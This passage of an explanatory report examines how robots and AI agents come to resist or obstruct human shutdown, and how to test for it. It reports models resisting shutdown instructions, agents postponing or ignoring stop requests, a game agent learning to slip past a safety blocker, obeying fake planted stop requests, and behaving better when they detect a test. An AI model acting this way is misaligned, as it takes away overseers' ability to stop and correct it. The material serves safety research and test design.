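The two explanations differ over how far clear wording can be trusted. If the model only needed to know which order came first, a good instruction should keep working when the task becomes more important. If the instruction works more like the cart's fixed penalty for blocking, a valuable enough task could outweigh it. The team did not settle this, because telling Gemini that it would be wiped raised the stakes for the model but did not make the maths problems any more important. A version with a much more important task would be a better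 test.

Thorstad is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks such experiments offer very little support for the claim that future agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody would have been harmed if the models had kept solving maths problems. There was also only one study, of one task, and the persistent resistance came mainly from Grok 4, which other researchers already regarded as unusually risky. He suggests that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

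That suggestion holds only for trials that included an instruction to allow shutdown, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten without one. He also cites DeepMind's clarified instructions as a sign that better wording removes the problem, but DeepMind tested them on Gemini, o3 and o4-mini. The instructions may also work on Grok 4, which DeepMind didn't test.

His caution about catastrophes is reasonable, but accepting it need not reassure a supervisor. The robot dog trials add a different task, a physical machine and a person who visibly presses a button, although they come from the same organisation as the maths test. They leave the cause partly open, because an explicit instruction to allow shutdown may not specify how to comply or what to do about the unfinished patrol. Repeating the trials with DeepMind's wording would show how much of the remaining resistance was due to confusion.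 Letting the dog finish its patrol first would remove the conflict, but an emergency stop cannot wait until the patrol ends.

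## What training on human interventions teaches a robot

Many robots learn while a person stands by to correct them, and engineers must decide how the training program records each correction. The program can record a takeover as the end of an attempt, a penalty, a label for a separate program or an example to copy. Engineers usually choose whatever helps the robot learn the task, but their choice also determines how the robot represents its supervisor.

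A robot may receive fewer interventions because it needs fewer, or because its supervisor can no longer see the problem or reach the button. With some ways of recording interventions, training rewards the robot equally in both cases.

### A takeover that ends the drive

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric car to stay in its lane on 250 metres of private road. The car earned a reward for its forward speed at every step, and the attempt ended when the safety driver took over. A high total therefore meant a long drive without a takeover. The program estimated the value of an action as

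*reward now + 0.9 × (1 − d) × estimated value of the next step*

where *d* is 1 if the attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise. If the car earns 2 per step, driving on without interruption is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. A takeover sets *d* to 1, and the same step is then worth only 2. The driver appears in this calculation only as the point where the reward stops, much as the supervisor did in the original cart example.

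After 11 training attempts totalling 15 minutes, the best version drove the whole road without a takeover. A car that only drove straight needed a takeover about every 23 metres.

This car was rewarded for receiving fewer takeovers, but it could do little to reduce them except drive better. It controlled only its steering and speed, and the automation switched off as soon as the driver used the brake, throttle or steering wheel. It also gave little weight to distant rewards, because the discount factor of 0.9 reduces a reward 50 steps ahead to about half a per cent of its value. Kendall and colleagues did foresee that a car that could choose where to go might reduce takeovers by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

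They also noticed that a driver may take over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as someone else wanting to use the road, so they added an "undo" command that restores the program to its state before the attempt. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires someone to judge the reason for every takeover.

### A penalty for each intervention

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervened and 0 for every other step. There was no reward for the task itself, so the robot had to learn mainly from the timing of the interventions. They reasoned that people notice mistakes more easily than they correct them. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, her decision shows that something had already gone wrong, even though the braking isn't an example of good driving.

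The timing of the interventions was very informative. In one simulation, a two-legged walker learned from an artificial expert that scored only about 20 on a scale where a good walker scores 100. The walker scored 12 when it learned by copying the expert's corrections and 103 when it learned from the penalty. The score under the penalty fell to 19 when the expert intervened at random moments. The method also worked on a real robot arm with a human operator. It learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes, with a success rate of 100 per cent, and reached 95 per cent at unfolding a cloth.

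The artificial expert nearly always intervened when its own action would have been better than the robot's by a set margin, and rarely otherwise, so the robot could make an intervention less likely only by acting better. Luo and colleagues' proof that the penalty does at least as well as copying relies on the same assumption. That assumption is reasonable when someone is watching an arm at a workbench, but a cart in a warehouse can also make an intervention less likely by getting in its supervisor's way.

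The table applies both kinds of record to the delivery cart. As before, driving slowly loses 0.5 in time and cuts the probability of a stop from 0.4 to 0.1.

| Policy | A stop ends the trip | Each stop carries a penalty of 1, and nothing else counts |
|---|---|---|
| Drive as usual, leaving her way free | 6 | −0.4 |
| Drive slowly everywhere | 8.5 | −0.1 |
| Drive slowly only where she can see it | 8.5 | −0.1 |
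| Stand between her and the button | 9 | 0 |

Neither record separates a cart that has become more careful from one that is careful only when she is watching, and both favour blocking her. The penalty is worse in one respect. Because nothing else counts, the delay from blocking doesn't count either, so the cart gains by blocking a supervisor who stops even one trip in a thousand. (A cart that never set out would also score 0, unless she intervened whenever it stood idle.)

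Luo and colleagues could reply that blocking is also bad behaviour, so the supervisor will intervene when she sees it. That works if she carries a pendant, because she can press it as the cart moves in front of the wall button, and the penalty falls on that move. If she has only the wall button, she can penalise only failed attempts at blocking, so training will favour successful ones.

### A program that takes her place

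An older method trains a program to imitate the supervisor's decisions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block any action that led to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic, such as shooting its own defences in Space Invaders. Each time the person blocked an action, a safe one replaced it and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a second program, the *blocker*, to make the same decisions, and it took over from the person.

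The agent then learned Pong and Space Invaders without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 5 to 0.1 per thousand frames. Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them did not eliminate them in any of the games. In Pong, they continued because the agent kept forgetting how bad they were and had to cause them again to relearn it.

The Road Runner experiment also showed that an agent can learn to get past a blocker. An agent in that game can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early version of the blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent began waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The agent had tried many things at random, one of them got past the blocker, and the score reinforced it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that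 the agent knew there was a blocker to deceive. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

A blocker sits between the planner and the motors, like a safety filter, so a cart can't get in its way. But it preserves the supervisor's past judgement, not her authority. If it learned from her stops in March, it will allow anything she first decided to forbid in April. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

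Those rounds take more human time as the agent improves. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. With an agent that attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number would take 110 days. Better blockers help somewhat. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), a blocker that used a model of the environment was on average 20 per cent more accurate than one without.

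### Corrections as examples to copy

Luo and colleagues compared their method with DAgger, which treats the supervisor as a teacher. In DAgger's most practical form, the robot works until she takes over. The program records each situation and what she did in it, adds these pairs to its data, and retrains the robot to match her actions as often as possible. Since a takeover carries no penalty, a cart trained this way gains nothing by preventing one. Takeovers become rarer only if the cart learns to act more as she would, which is the right reason for them to decline. But it also copies her clumsy corrections, as the simulated walker did.

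Recent robot models combine copying with reward. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how one of these models improves through practice:

1. The robot attempts a task, such as making an espresso. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. People then label the whole attempt a success or a failure.
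2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The training program marks each action "positive" if it improved that prediction by more than a threshold, and "negative" otherwise. It marks every human correction "positive" without checking.
4. The robot model learns from all the actions together with their marks. When it goes to work, its instruction asks for "positive" actions.

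On the espresso task and on folding varied laundry, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Corrections can't account for all of the improvement, because the model also learned without them to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up in 97 per cent of trials. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. They note that taking over is disruptive and that even experts don't correct consistently, which is hard to reconcile with marking every correction "positive".

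The reward in this method counts success and time but not interventions. That is better than penalising interventions, but they still affect the score indirectly. If an expert rescues a failing attempt, it counts as a success, so the robot has a reason to accept help. If a child walks in and she halts an attempt that was going well, the attempt takes longer or fails. A cart trained on this reward would gain by letting its supervisor pick up a dropped box and lose by letting her cancel the delivery. A rescue may also make the careless move before it look harmless, because that move is now part of a successful attempt.

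None of this shows that the espresso robot obstructs anyone. It is two arms on a fixed mount, and it explores little beyond its own variation and what its human correctors show it. A mobile robot trained for months among people would have more chances to learn that some positions lead to fewer delays.

*BEE* (2026) drops the assumption that every correction is right in every detail. It trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent her corrections would be in each direction. The robot has to stay close to the predicted correction where she is consistent and may find its own solution where she varies. Each deviation is weighted in inverse proportion to the variance of her corrections. If her steering corrections have a standard deviation of 0.1 and her speed corrections 0.5, a deviation in steering counts 25 times as much as an equal deviation in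 speed.

This seems a better reading of what people mean by a correction. But it would fail for a supervisor whose corrections vary widely because the emergencies are all different. The robot would then have the most freedom where she had the most reason to step in.

### A hand on the robot's arm

A person next to a robot can also correct it by taking hold of it. How the robot responds depends largely on its training with simulated pushes. Engineers commonly push a simulated legged robot at random and reward it for keeping to its planned motion. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this makes robots stiff. The robot is rewarded for the same motion however hard something pushes it, so its policy learns to resist with whatever force keeps it on course. It then resists a restraining hand, or a tether of the kind that held the two H1 robots, as it would any other disturbance.

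Training a humanoid to stay upright when pushed makes it safer, because a falling humanoid is dangerous. *iGPC* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to grab a nearby rail when pushed. When pushes changed its speed by 2.0 to 2.5 metres per second, it fell in 4.88 per cent of trials, compared with 18.36 per cent for a policy that used only its legs. But such a robot would presumably also grab the rail if a supervisor tried to drag it away from something.

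In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured how hard a Unitree G1 resists being pulled. They pulled its wrist with a force gauge while it held a pose, and separately simulated a person trying to pull free of its hug.

| Policy | Peak force to move the real robot's wrist | Force at the hand in the simulated hug |
|---|---|---|
| Follows motions, trained without pushes | 24.59 N | Above 20 N |
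| Follows motions, trained with pushes of up to 30 N | 51.14 N | Above 13 N |
| GentleHumanoid, with its limit set to 10 N | About 10 N | About 10 N |

Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The push-trained robot took five times as much force to move as the gentle one, and twice as much as a robot trained without pushes. But in the hug, it resisted less than the robot trained without pushes, so pushes alone don't explain the stiffness.

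Margolis and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a stiff policy and a compliant one on the same distribution of pushes but rewarding them differently. For the compliant policy, a program calculated how the whole body should move if the hand gave way like a spring, by a distance equal to the force divided by a chosen stiffness. The policy received only the original motion as input but was rewarded for matching the yielding one, so it had to infer the push from its joints. At a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a 20-newton pull should move the hand 20 centimetres. The same pull moves the stiff policy's hand less than 4 centimetres, because its stiffness is about 550 newtons per metre. In unexpected collisions, the compliant policy applied nearly half the force of the stiff one. However, it followed some undisturbed motions less accurately, with an average joint error of 5 degrees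 instead of 2 when picking up a box.

GentleHumanoid uses a similar virtual spring but caps its force, so the arm should never pull harder than the limit, however far someone has moved it. On the real robot, forces sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons. For the same purpose, *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) uses a training reward that favours contact forces within a comfortable range.

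Compliance could remove the delivery cart's incentive to block its supervisor without any change to its reward. If the cart rolls aside at a light push, she can still reach the button. Blocking her is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, less than the 6 for leaving her way free. This holds only while the cart's planner can't adjust the stiffness. In both humanoid systems a user sets how firmly the robot resists, but Margolis and colleagues expect robots at work to need a stiffness that changes with the task. A planner that could choose its own stiffness would gain by staying soft until she tried to get past, then stiffening.

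### After she lets go

A robot that gives way when a person pushes it may still not do what that person wants. *CompliantBot* (2026) states the usual aim, which is for a humanoid to yield when someone guides its wrist or steadies its torso, keep its balance, and resume its task once the force is gone. In *CompliantWBC* (2026), a heavy humanoid takes a 100-newton bar from an operator, lets its wrists yield, spreads the load through its body, and returns to a stable walk.

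When a person and a robot carry something together, the person wants the robot to resume its task after being pushed or pulled. But if a handler has just pulled the robot away from a staircase, resuming the task means heading for the stairs again, because the robot represents her pull as a force that lasts a few seconds and doesn't change its plan. The driverless forklift in Washington State had the same fault.

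*Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) treats touch as a command instead. An operator leads a robot with wheeled legs by the end of its arm. The robot estimates the force from its motors and joints and converts it into movement of its base. Because it has no planned path to return to, it should stop when she lets go. The operator can therefore control the robot by hand, but in this demonstration it had no other task that a pull could interrupt. A robot with its own task would also have to stay stopped after a firm pull. Training it to recover from pushes or yield to them doesn't teach this, so it would need a separate reward term.

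### Training a robot to do nothing

Training can also teach a robot model to refuse an action that would injure someone. Filming robots injuring people would be unethical, so Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*, made synthetic examples. They took opening frames from real recordings of robot arms and used an image model to add a hazard, for example by replacing a cup with a knife and placing a human hand beside it. A video model then generated what might happen next. The dataset has 12,000 training clips, half hazardous and half ordinary recordings, and 1,200 hazardous test clips. The six hazard categories are direct harm to a hand, direct harm to a whole person, fire, electricity, water and falling objects.

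In hazardous scenes, the correct response is a *no-op*, or no movement. Any predicted movement above a threshold of 0.01 counts as unsafe. Thirteen robot models were unsafe in at least 95 per cent of the tests. Yin and colleagues then trained one of them, WoG, on the dataset, and its unsafe rate fell from 98.92 to 9.67 per cent. After training, the rate was lowest for scenes with a hand, at 0.5 per cent, and highest for falling objects, at 18 per cent. The training also made WoG somewhat worse at ordinary work. Its success rate on one set of harmless simulated tasks fell from 73.7 to 64.1 per cent.

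The high initial rates are weaker evidence of unsafe behavior than they seem, because most of these models produce some movement whatever they see, and the threshold counts even moving a knife away from a hand as unsafe. The improvement is also hard to interpret. Every hazardous training clip is synthetic and every safe one is real, so WoG may partly have learned to stand still when a picture looks edited. Testing it on edited pictures without a hazard would help show whether it did.

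None of the six categories shows a person trying to stop the robot. A model trained on them might still learn something that helps a supervisor, since an arm that freezes when a hand comes near is easier to switch off than one that keeps working. But the model would be learning to avoid injuring people, and a robot that stands still can also block a supervisor, as it did under the separation rule. If someone added clips of a supervisor reaching for a button behind the robot's arm, the right response would be to move the arm out of her way, and the current measure would count that as unsafe.

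Yin and colleagues plan to extend the training beyond standing still to actions that resolve a hazard. Examples of a robot clearing the way to its own stop button would fit that plan, but someone would have to decide to include them.

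## Tests for whether an agent leaves its supervisor able to intervene

A robot can avoid injuring anyone and refuse every dangerous order, yet still park where it blocks the supervisor from reaching its stop button. A test can detect this only if it records whether the supervisor could have stopped the robot.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Most recent safety benchmarks for robots test a vision-language model of the kind that might choose a robot's actions. They show the model pictures or video and score its answers, with no robot involved.

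*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well models choose what a robot should do next, using 1,092 tasks based on a single picture and 540 based on a sequence of frames. The model can carry on, refuse, ask a question or carry on with stated precautions. In the sequences, where something may already have gone wrong, it can also fix the problem itself or hand over to a person. An answer counts as correct only if the choice, the account of the risk and the proposed action are all acceptable. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 16 models, with 56.1 per cent on single pictures and 61.5 per cent on sequences.

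Models made two kinds of mistake about when to hand over to a person. Claude Opus 5.5 called for a person in 22.2 per cent of the cases that the robot could have fixed alone. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, tried to fix the problem alone in 84.9 per cent of the cases that needed a person. Safety training eliminated that second mistake in a smaller Qwen model, but its rate of unnecessary calls rose from 7.1 to 55.6 per cent.

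*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a model notices when an ordinary instruction is dangerous in a particular room. It contains 1,512 pairs of instructions, each pair accompanied by one picture. In one picture, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. The model gets a pair right only if it approves the safe instruction and rejects the dangerous one.

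Lu and colleagues tested 16 models but left three out of their averages because these were related to the software that made the pictures. The other 13 got 24.1 per cent of pairs right on average, and the best, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, got 38.6 per cent. Tossing a coin for each instruction would give 25 per cent. But the models weren't guessing, because in 70 per cent of pairs they gave both instructions the same verdict, usually "safe". Several of these models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have successors that may do better.

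*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) contains 438 videos of household robots about to cause harm. A model has to report when the danger starts. It gets the full 100 points if its warning comes after the robot has visibly begun the dangerous movement and at least 200 milliseconds before the harm becomes unavoidable. Of 16 existing models, the small open model InternVL3.5-8B had the highest average, at 28.42 points, and GPT-5.1 averaged 21.12. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in nearly all the videos, but in two thirds of them the alarm came before the dangerous movement began. Every video contains a hazard, so a model that always raised an alarm would miss none.

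None of the three papers measures the supervisor's ability to intervene. *EmbodiSafety* comes closest, but it measures whether the robot asks for help, and a supervisor most needs a stop button when the robot hasn't asked. The 200 milliseconds in *HomeSafe-Bench* may be enough for an automatic stop but are too short for a person to walk to a wall button. *ROBOSHACKLES* trains robot arms to freeze near a hand, and it doesn't measure the supervisor's ability to intervene either.

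There is a partial exception. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, include 25 simulated household tasks in which a supervisor orders the robot to stop or to change what it is doing. They compared four simulated control programs:

- Two had no way of noticing such an order, and so never obeyed one.
- One that writes its own code as it works noticed 56 per cent of the orders and obeyed 40 per cent.
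- One with an added permission layer noticed and obeyed all of them, but finished only 52 per cent of its tasks.

The extreme scores mostly reflect what Qin and colleagues built into each program. The benchmark also delivers every order directly to the robot, so a robot gains nothing by standing between the supervisor and a button.

### Shutdown requests in recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, test software agents, but their method could carry over to robots. They published it in October. It works as follows:

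1. Take a recording of an agent at work, for example fixing a bug in a program.
2. Cut the recording off at a chosen point.
3. Insert a request to shut down, such as a notice that the team has cancelled the task.
4. Give all of this to the model under test, and record whether it stops, postpones, refuses or simply keeps working.

The model can first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator. The 63,000 tests covered every combination of seven models, 150 recordings, six requests and ten positions in each recording.

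| Recordings | Failure to stop, all seven models | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| SWE-chat (sessions with real developers) | 1.4% | 6.1% |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed at most 0.3 per cent of the time on each of the three. Qwen would have seemed nearly as reliable if it had been tested only on fixing bugs. Failure rates also depended on when the request came. On the bug fixes, they rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, where more agents wrote that they had nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, they peaked around the middle.

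These results support both explanations of the earlier shutdown experiments, that the instructions were unclear and that stopping conflicted with the task. In the developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender can't explain them. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent wrote that the task came first. But in nearly a fifth, it agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing, which looks like confusion.

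Removing the signature check made most models less obedient. Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Without the check, some models also obeyed fake stop requests that Biyani and colleagues had planted in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, and Fable 5 stopped for one. A robot that accepts a stop request from anyone could be fooled in the same way.

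A fixed set of shutdown scenarios goes stale because developers publish it, and later models may then train on it. Those models can learn the right response to those particular scenarios, or learn to recognise them as tests, without becoming any more willing to stop elsewhere. *ShutdownMod* can put its requests into fresh recordings each time. (The wording of the six requests is now public too, so testers will have to keep changing it.)

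Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method only measures what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of sending requests would get a perfect score, as would the delivery cart while it was parked in front of the button.

### A paired test for the delivery cart

A better test would begin before anyone tries to stop the machine. The design below is an illustration that nobody has run. Like *GuardianBench*, it keeps the scene fixed and changes one thing at a time.

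The cart has to carry a box past a marked spot near the wall button. The spot holds the supervisor, a bystander who never uses the button, a mannequin dressed like the supervisor, or a post. The button is either live or dead, and a lamp on it shows which. This gives eight combinations. Before the test, the cart needs enough practice to learn what the lamp means and that only the supervisor presses the button.

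The testers run all eight on two floor layouts. Driving between the spot and the button is a detour that loses the cart 1 on one layout and a shortcut that gains it 1 on the other.

People near the cart need some other protection when the wall button doesn't work. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* treats the emergency stop as a supplement to the light curtain and the layout of the work area, which reduce the risk most. The testers could likewise rely on a separate barrier and a pendant, as long as the cart has no information about the pendant. If it did, it would have less reason to block the wall button.

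The earlier figures give a prediction for each kind of cart. A delivery is worth 10, and the supervisor stops 40 per cent of deliveries if she can. The cart that treats stops as evidence assumes that those 40 per cent would do 20 points of harm. The cart that values her control gets a *v* of 4 when she can reach a working button, and ignores her presses when it plans. In the table, "blocks" means that the cart drives between the spot and the button.

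| Cart | Detour: supervisor, live button | Detour: the other seven | Shortcut: supervisor, live button | Shortcut: the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance and has no model of stops | Leaves way free | Leaves way free | Blocks | Blocks |
| Predicts people and counts a stop as a lost delivery | Blocks | Leaves way free | Blocks | Blocks |
| Treats a stop as evidence | Leaves way free | Stays parked | Leaves way free | Stays parked |
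| Leaves stops out of its planning | Leaves way free | Leaves way free | Blocks | Blocks |
| Values her control | Leaves way free | Leaves way free | Leaves way free | Blocks |

The cart that treats stops as evidence has the most unusual pattern. It stays where it is if nobody can catch the harmful deliveries, because setting out is then worth −2 on average, or −1 with the shortcut. It would also set out if a bystander could press the button and knew which deliveries were harmful.

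A cart that only keeps its distance from the supervisor chooses the same routes as a cart that leaves stops out of its planning. To tell them apart, the supervisor could stop the cart often during several weeks of further learning, and the testers could then repeat the trials. A cart whose learning rule excludes stops should behave as before, but one that only keeps its distance may have learned to block her, since the distance rule doesn't prevent that.

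The bystander, the mannequin and the post help show how a cart identifies its supervisor. If a cart built to value its supervisor's control takes the shortcut past the post but leaves the way free for the bystander, it is responding to people in general. If it also leaves the way free for the mannequin, it may be responding to shape or clothing. The mannequin can also reveal a planner that relies on people to step aside, because a cart with such a planner will drive towards the mannequin and brake late, but will steer round the post from the start.

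### Telling the failures apart

Route choices alone would not show whether the supervisor was hurt, delayed or avoided, so the testers need several measurements.

| Failure | What to record | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Contact force, smallest distance, dropped loads | Counts whether the button is live or dead |
| Blocking | Extra seconds she would need to reach the button, compared with a parked cart | Greater when the button is live |
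| Evasion | Time out of her sight, speed when she is watching and when she is not, time from her press to standstill | Cart hides from her, behaves better only when watched, or keeps going after a press |
| Accidental obstruction | The same extra seconds as for blocking | No greater when the button is live |

Comparing trials with live and dead stop buttons separates obstruction caused by an incentive to prevent a stop from obstruction that is a side effect. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents uses the same idea: change what an action achieves and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the cart delays the supervisor by more than two seconds in 30 per cent of trials with a live button and 12 per cent with a dead one. About 12 of the 30 percentage points are then accidental, and 18 come from the incentive. Changing the cart's objective might remove the 18, but the rest would need a different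 floor plan or a limit on obstruction. The comparison can understate the incentive if the objective also has a term that protects working buttons, because that term reduces obstruction when the button is live.

She should also press the button at different points in the trip, because the timing can matter a great deal. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm models not to do a particular task, such as turning on a stove. They then let the original model begin the task and switched control to the retrained one partway through. Some retrained models that never turned on the stove when they started from the beginning turned it on every time they took over in the middle.

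Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model to hold still and keep its grip. It completed the forbidden task in 1.3 per cent of simulated takeovers and dropped nothing. A test that recorded only whether the task ended would not have distinguished dropping the bottle from holding it.

Two further counts would guard against misleading results. The first is the number of completed deliveries, because a cart that never moves obstructs nobody. Qin and colleagues likewise warn against rewarding a system for refusing everything. For the second, the testers should plant some deliveries known to be harmful and count how many the supervisor stops. If she lets most of them through despite having a clear path to a working button, the problem is her understanding rather than her access.

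### How many trials

If a cart fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. *Physical AI* gives the result:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
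| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robot arms to between 10 and 60 trials. Even a perfect record in such a test would be compatible with a failure on one trip in twenty. A cart that makes 200 trips a day and fails on 0.1 per cent of them would fail about once every five days. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

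Running 3,000 trials for all eight combinations on both floors would mean 48,000 trials, or 1,600 hours at two minutes each. Only the two cases with the supervisor and a live button need such a strict limit, and they would take 200 hours. Detecting an incentive takes far fewer trials. About 80 with a live button and 80 with a dead one would detect a difference between 30 and 12 per cent four times out of five.

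Recording the delay in seconds, instead of only whether it exceeded two, should further reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison of robots in which establishing a difference took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score. The survey also recommends writing down the criteria beforehand and having someone else do the scoring. For the cart, whoever measures the delays from video should not know whether the button was live.

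The formula assumes that trials are independent, but a box that the cart leaves in front of the button in the morning affects every delivery until someone moves it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory in which robots do one job after another without a reset, advises testers to treat a whole run as the statistical unit, or at least to allow for the dependence between jobs. In the worst case, 3,000 clean deliveries spread over 30 shifts count as only 30 trials, and up to about 10 per cent of shifts could still include a failure. A cart that has passed 3,000 trials with one supervisor may also fail with a shorter one, or one who uses a wheelchair.

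A clean record also depends on what the testers looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical treatments, says that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the testers logged only collisions, a cart that blocked the button on every trip would have a clean record.

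### Simulated floors and real ones

A simulator can run 48,000 trials without endangering anyone, but a simulated supervisor moves and reacts as a programmer expected. The size of the resulting error is hard to predict, though *GuardianBench* gives some idea of it for pictures. Lu and colleagues repeated their test with 50 real photographs, and the 16 models together got 49.4 per cent of those pairs right, compared with about 27 per cent for the generated pictures. The instructions for the photographs were written independently, which may explain some of the difference. The models that missed the most dangers in generated pictures also tended to miss the most in real ones. Together, these results suggest that simulated tests are better for ranking machines than for estimating how often they will fail.

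The best available remedy is to run the same cases in both settings, with more physical trials than the ten run with the robot dog, and measure how closely the results agree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that combining paired results can reduce the number of physical trials needed by up to a quarter when the two sets correlate strongly, but not otherwise.

Testers can also use the simulator to decide which physical trials would be most informative. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this for robots that grasp objects, by searching for the conditions in which they succeed half the time. The cart with a *v* of 4 should switch to blocking once the shortcut saves more than 4, so physical trials with savings of 3, 4 and 5 would show whether the real cart switches at the same point. Trials chosen this way fail more often than ordinary trips, so testers still need a random sample of normal work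 to estimate the overall failure rate.

### Agents that recognise a test

A cart controlled by a large language model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, and a mannequin in a supervisor's vest is strong evidence of a test.

To measure how obvious their own tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Tests built from standard benchmarks averaged about 0.95 or higher. Those built from real developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts of genuine use. The tests built from sessions were less recognisable when the request came later, after more ordinary work. The agent under test may rate transcripts differently from these two models, but using recorded work seems to be the best way so far to make tests resemble genuine use.

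The equivalent for a robot is to test it during normal shifts. Supervisors already stop machines for real reasons, so a warehouse that logs the cart's position before every button press would collect evidence from real stops, which staged trials can't provide. Testers can add staged presses at random times between the real ones. Maintenance already leaves some buttons dead, and the supervisor has to carry a pendant then anyway. The testers could put the mannequin in the aisle a month before the trials begin, or omit it and rely on the comparison between live and dead buttons.

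They should then compare the cart's behaviour in announced and unannounced trials. If it blocks the supervisor in 1 per cent of announced trials and 10 per cent of unannounced ones, the 10 per cent figure is the better estimate of how often it will block her at work.
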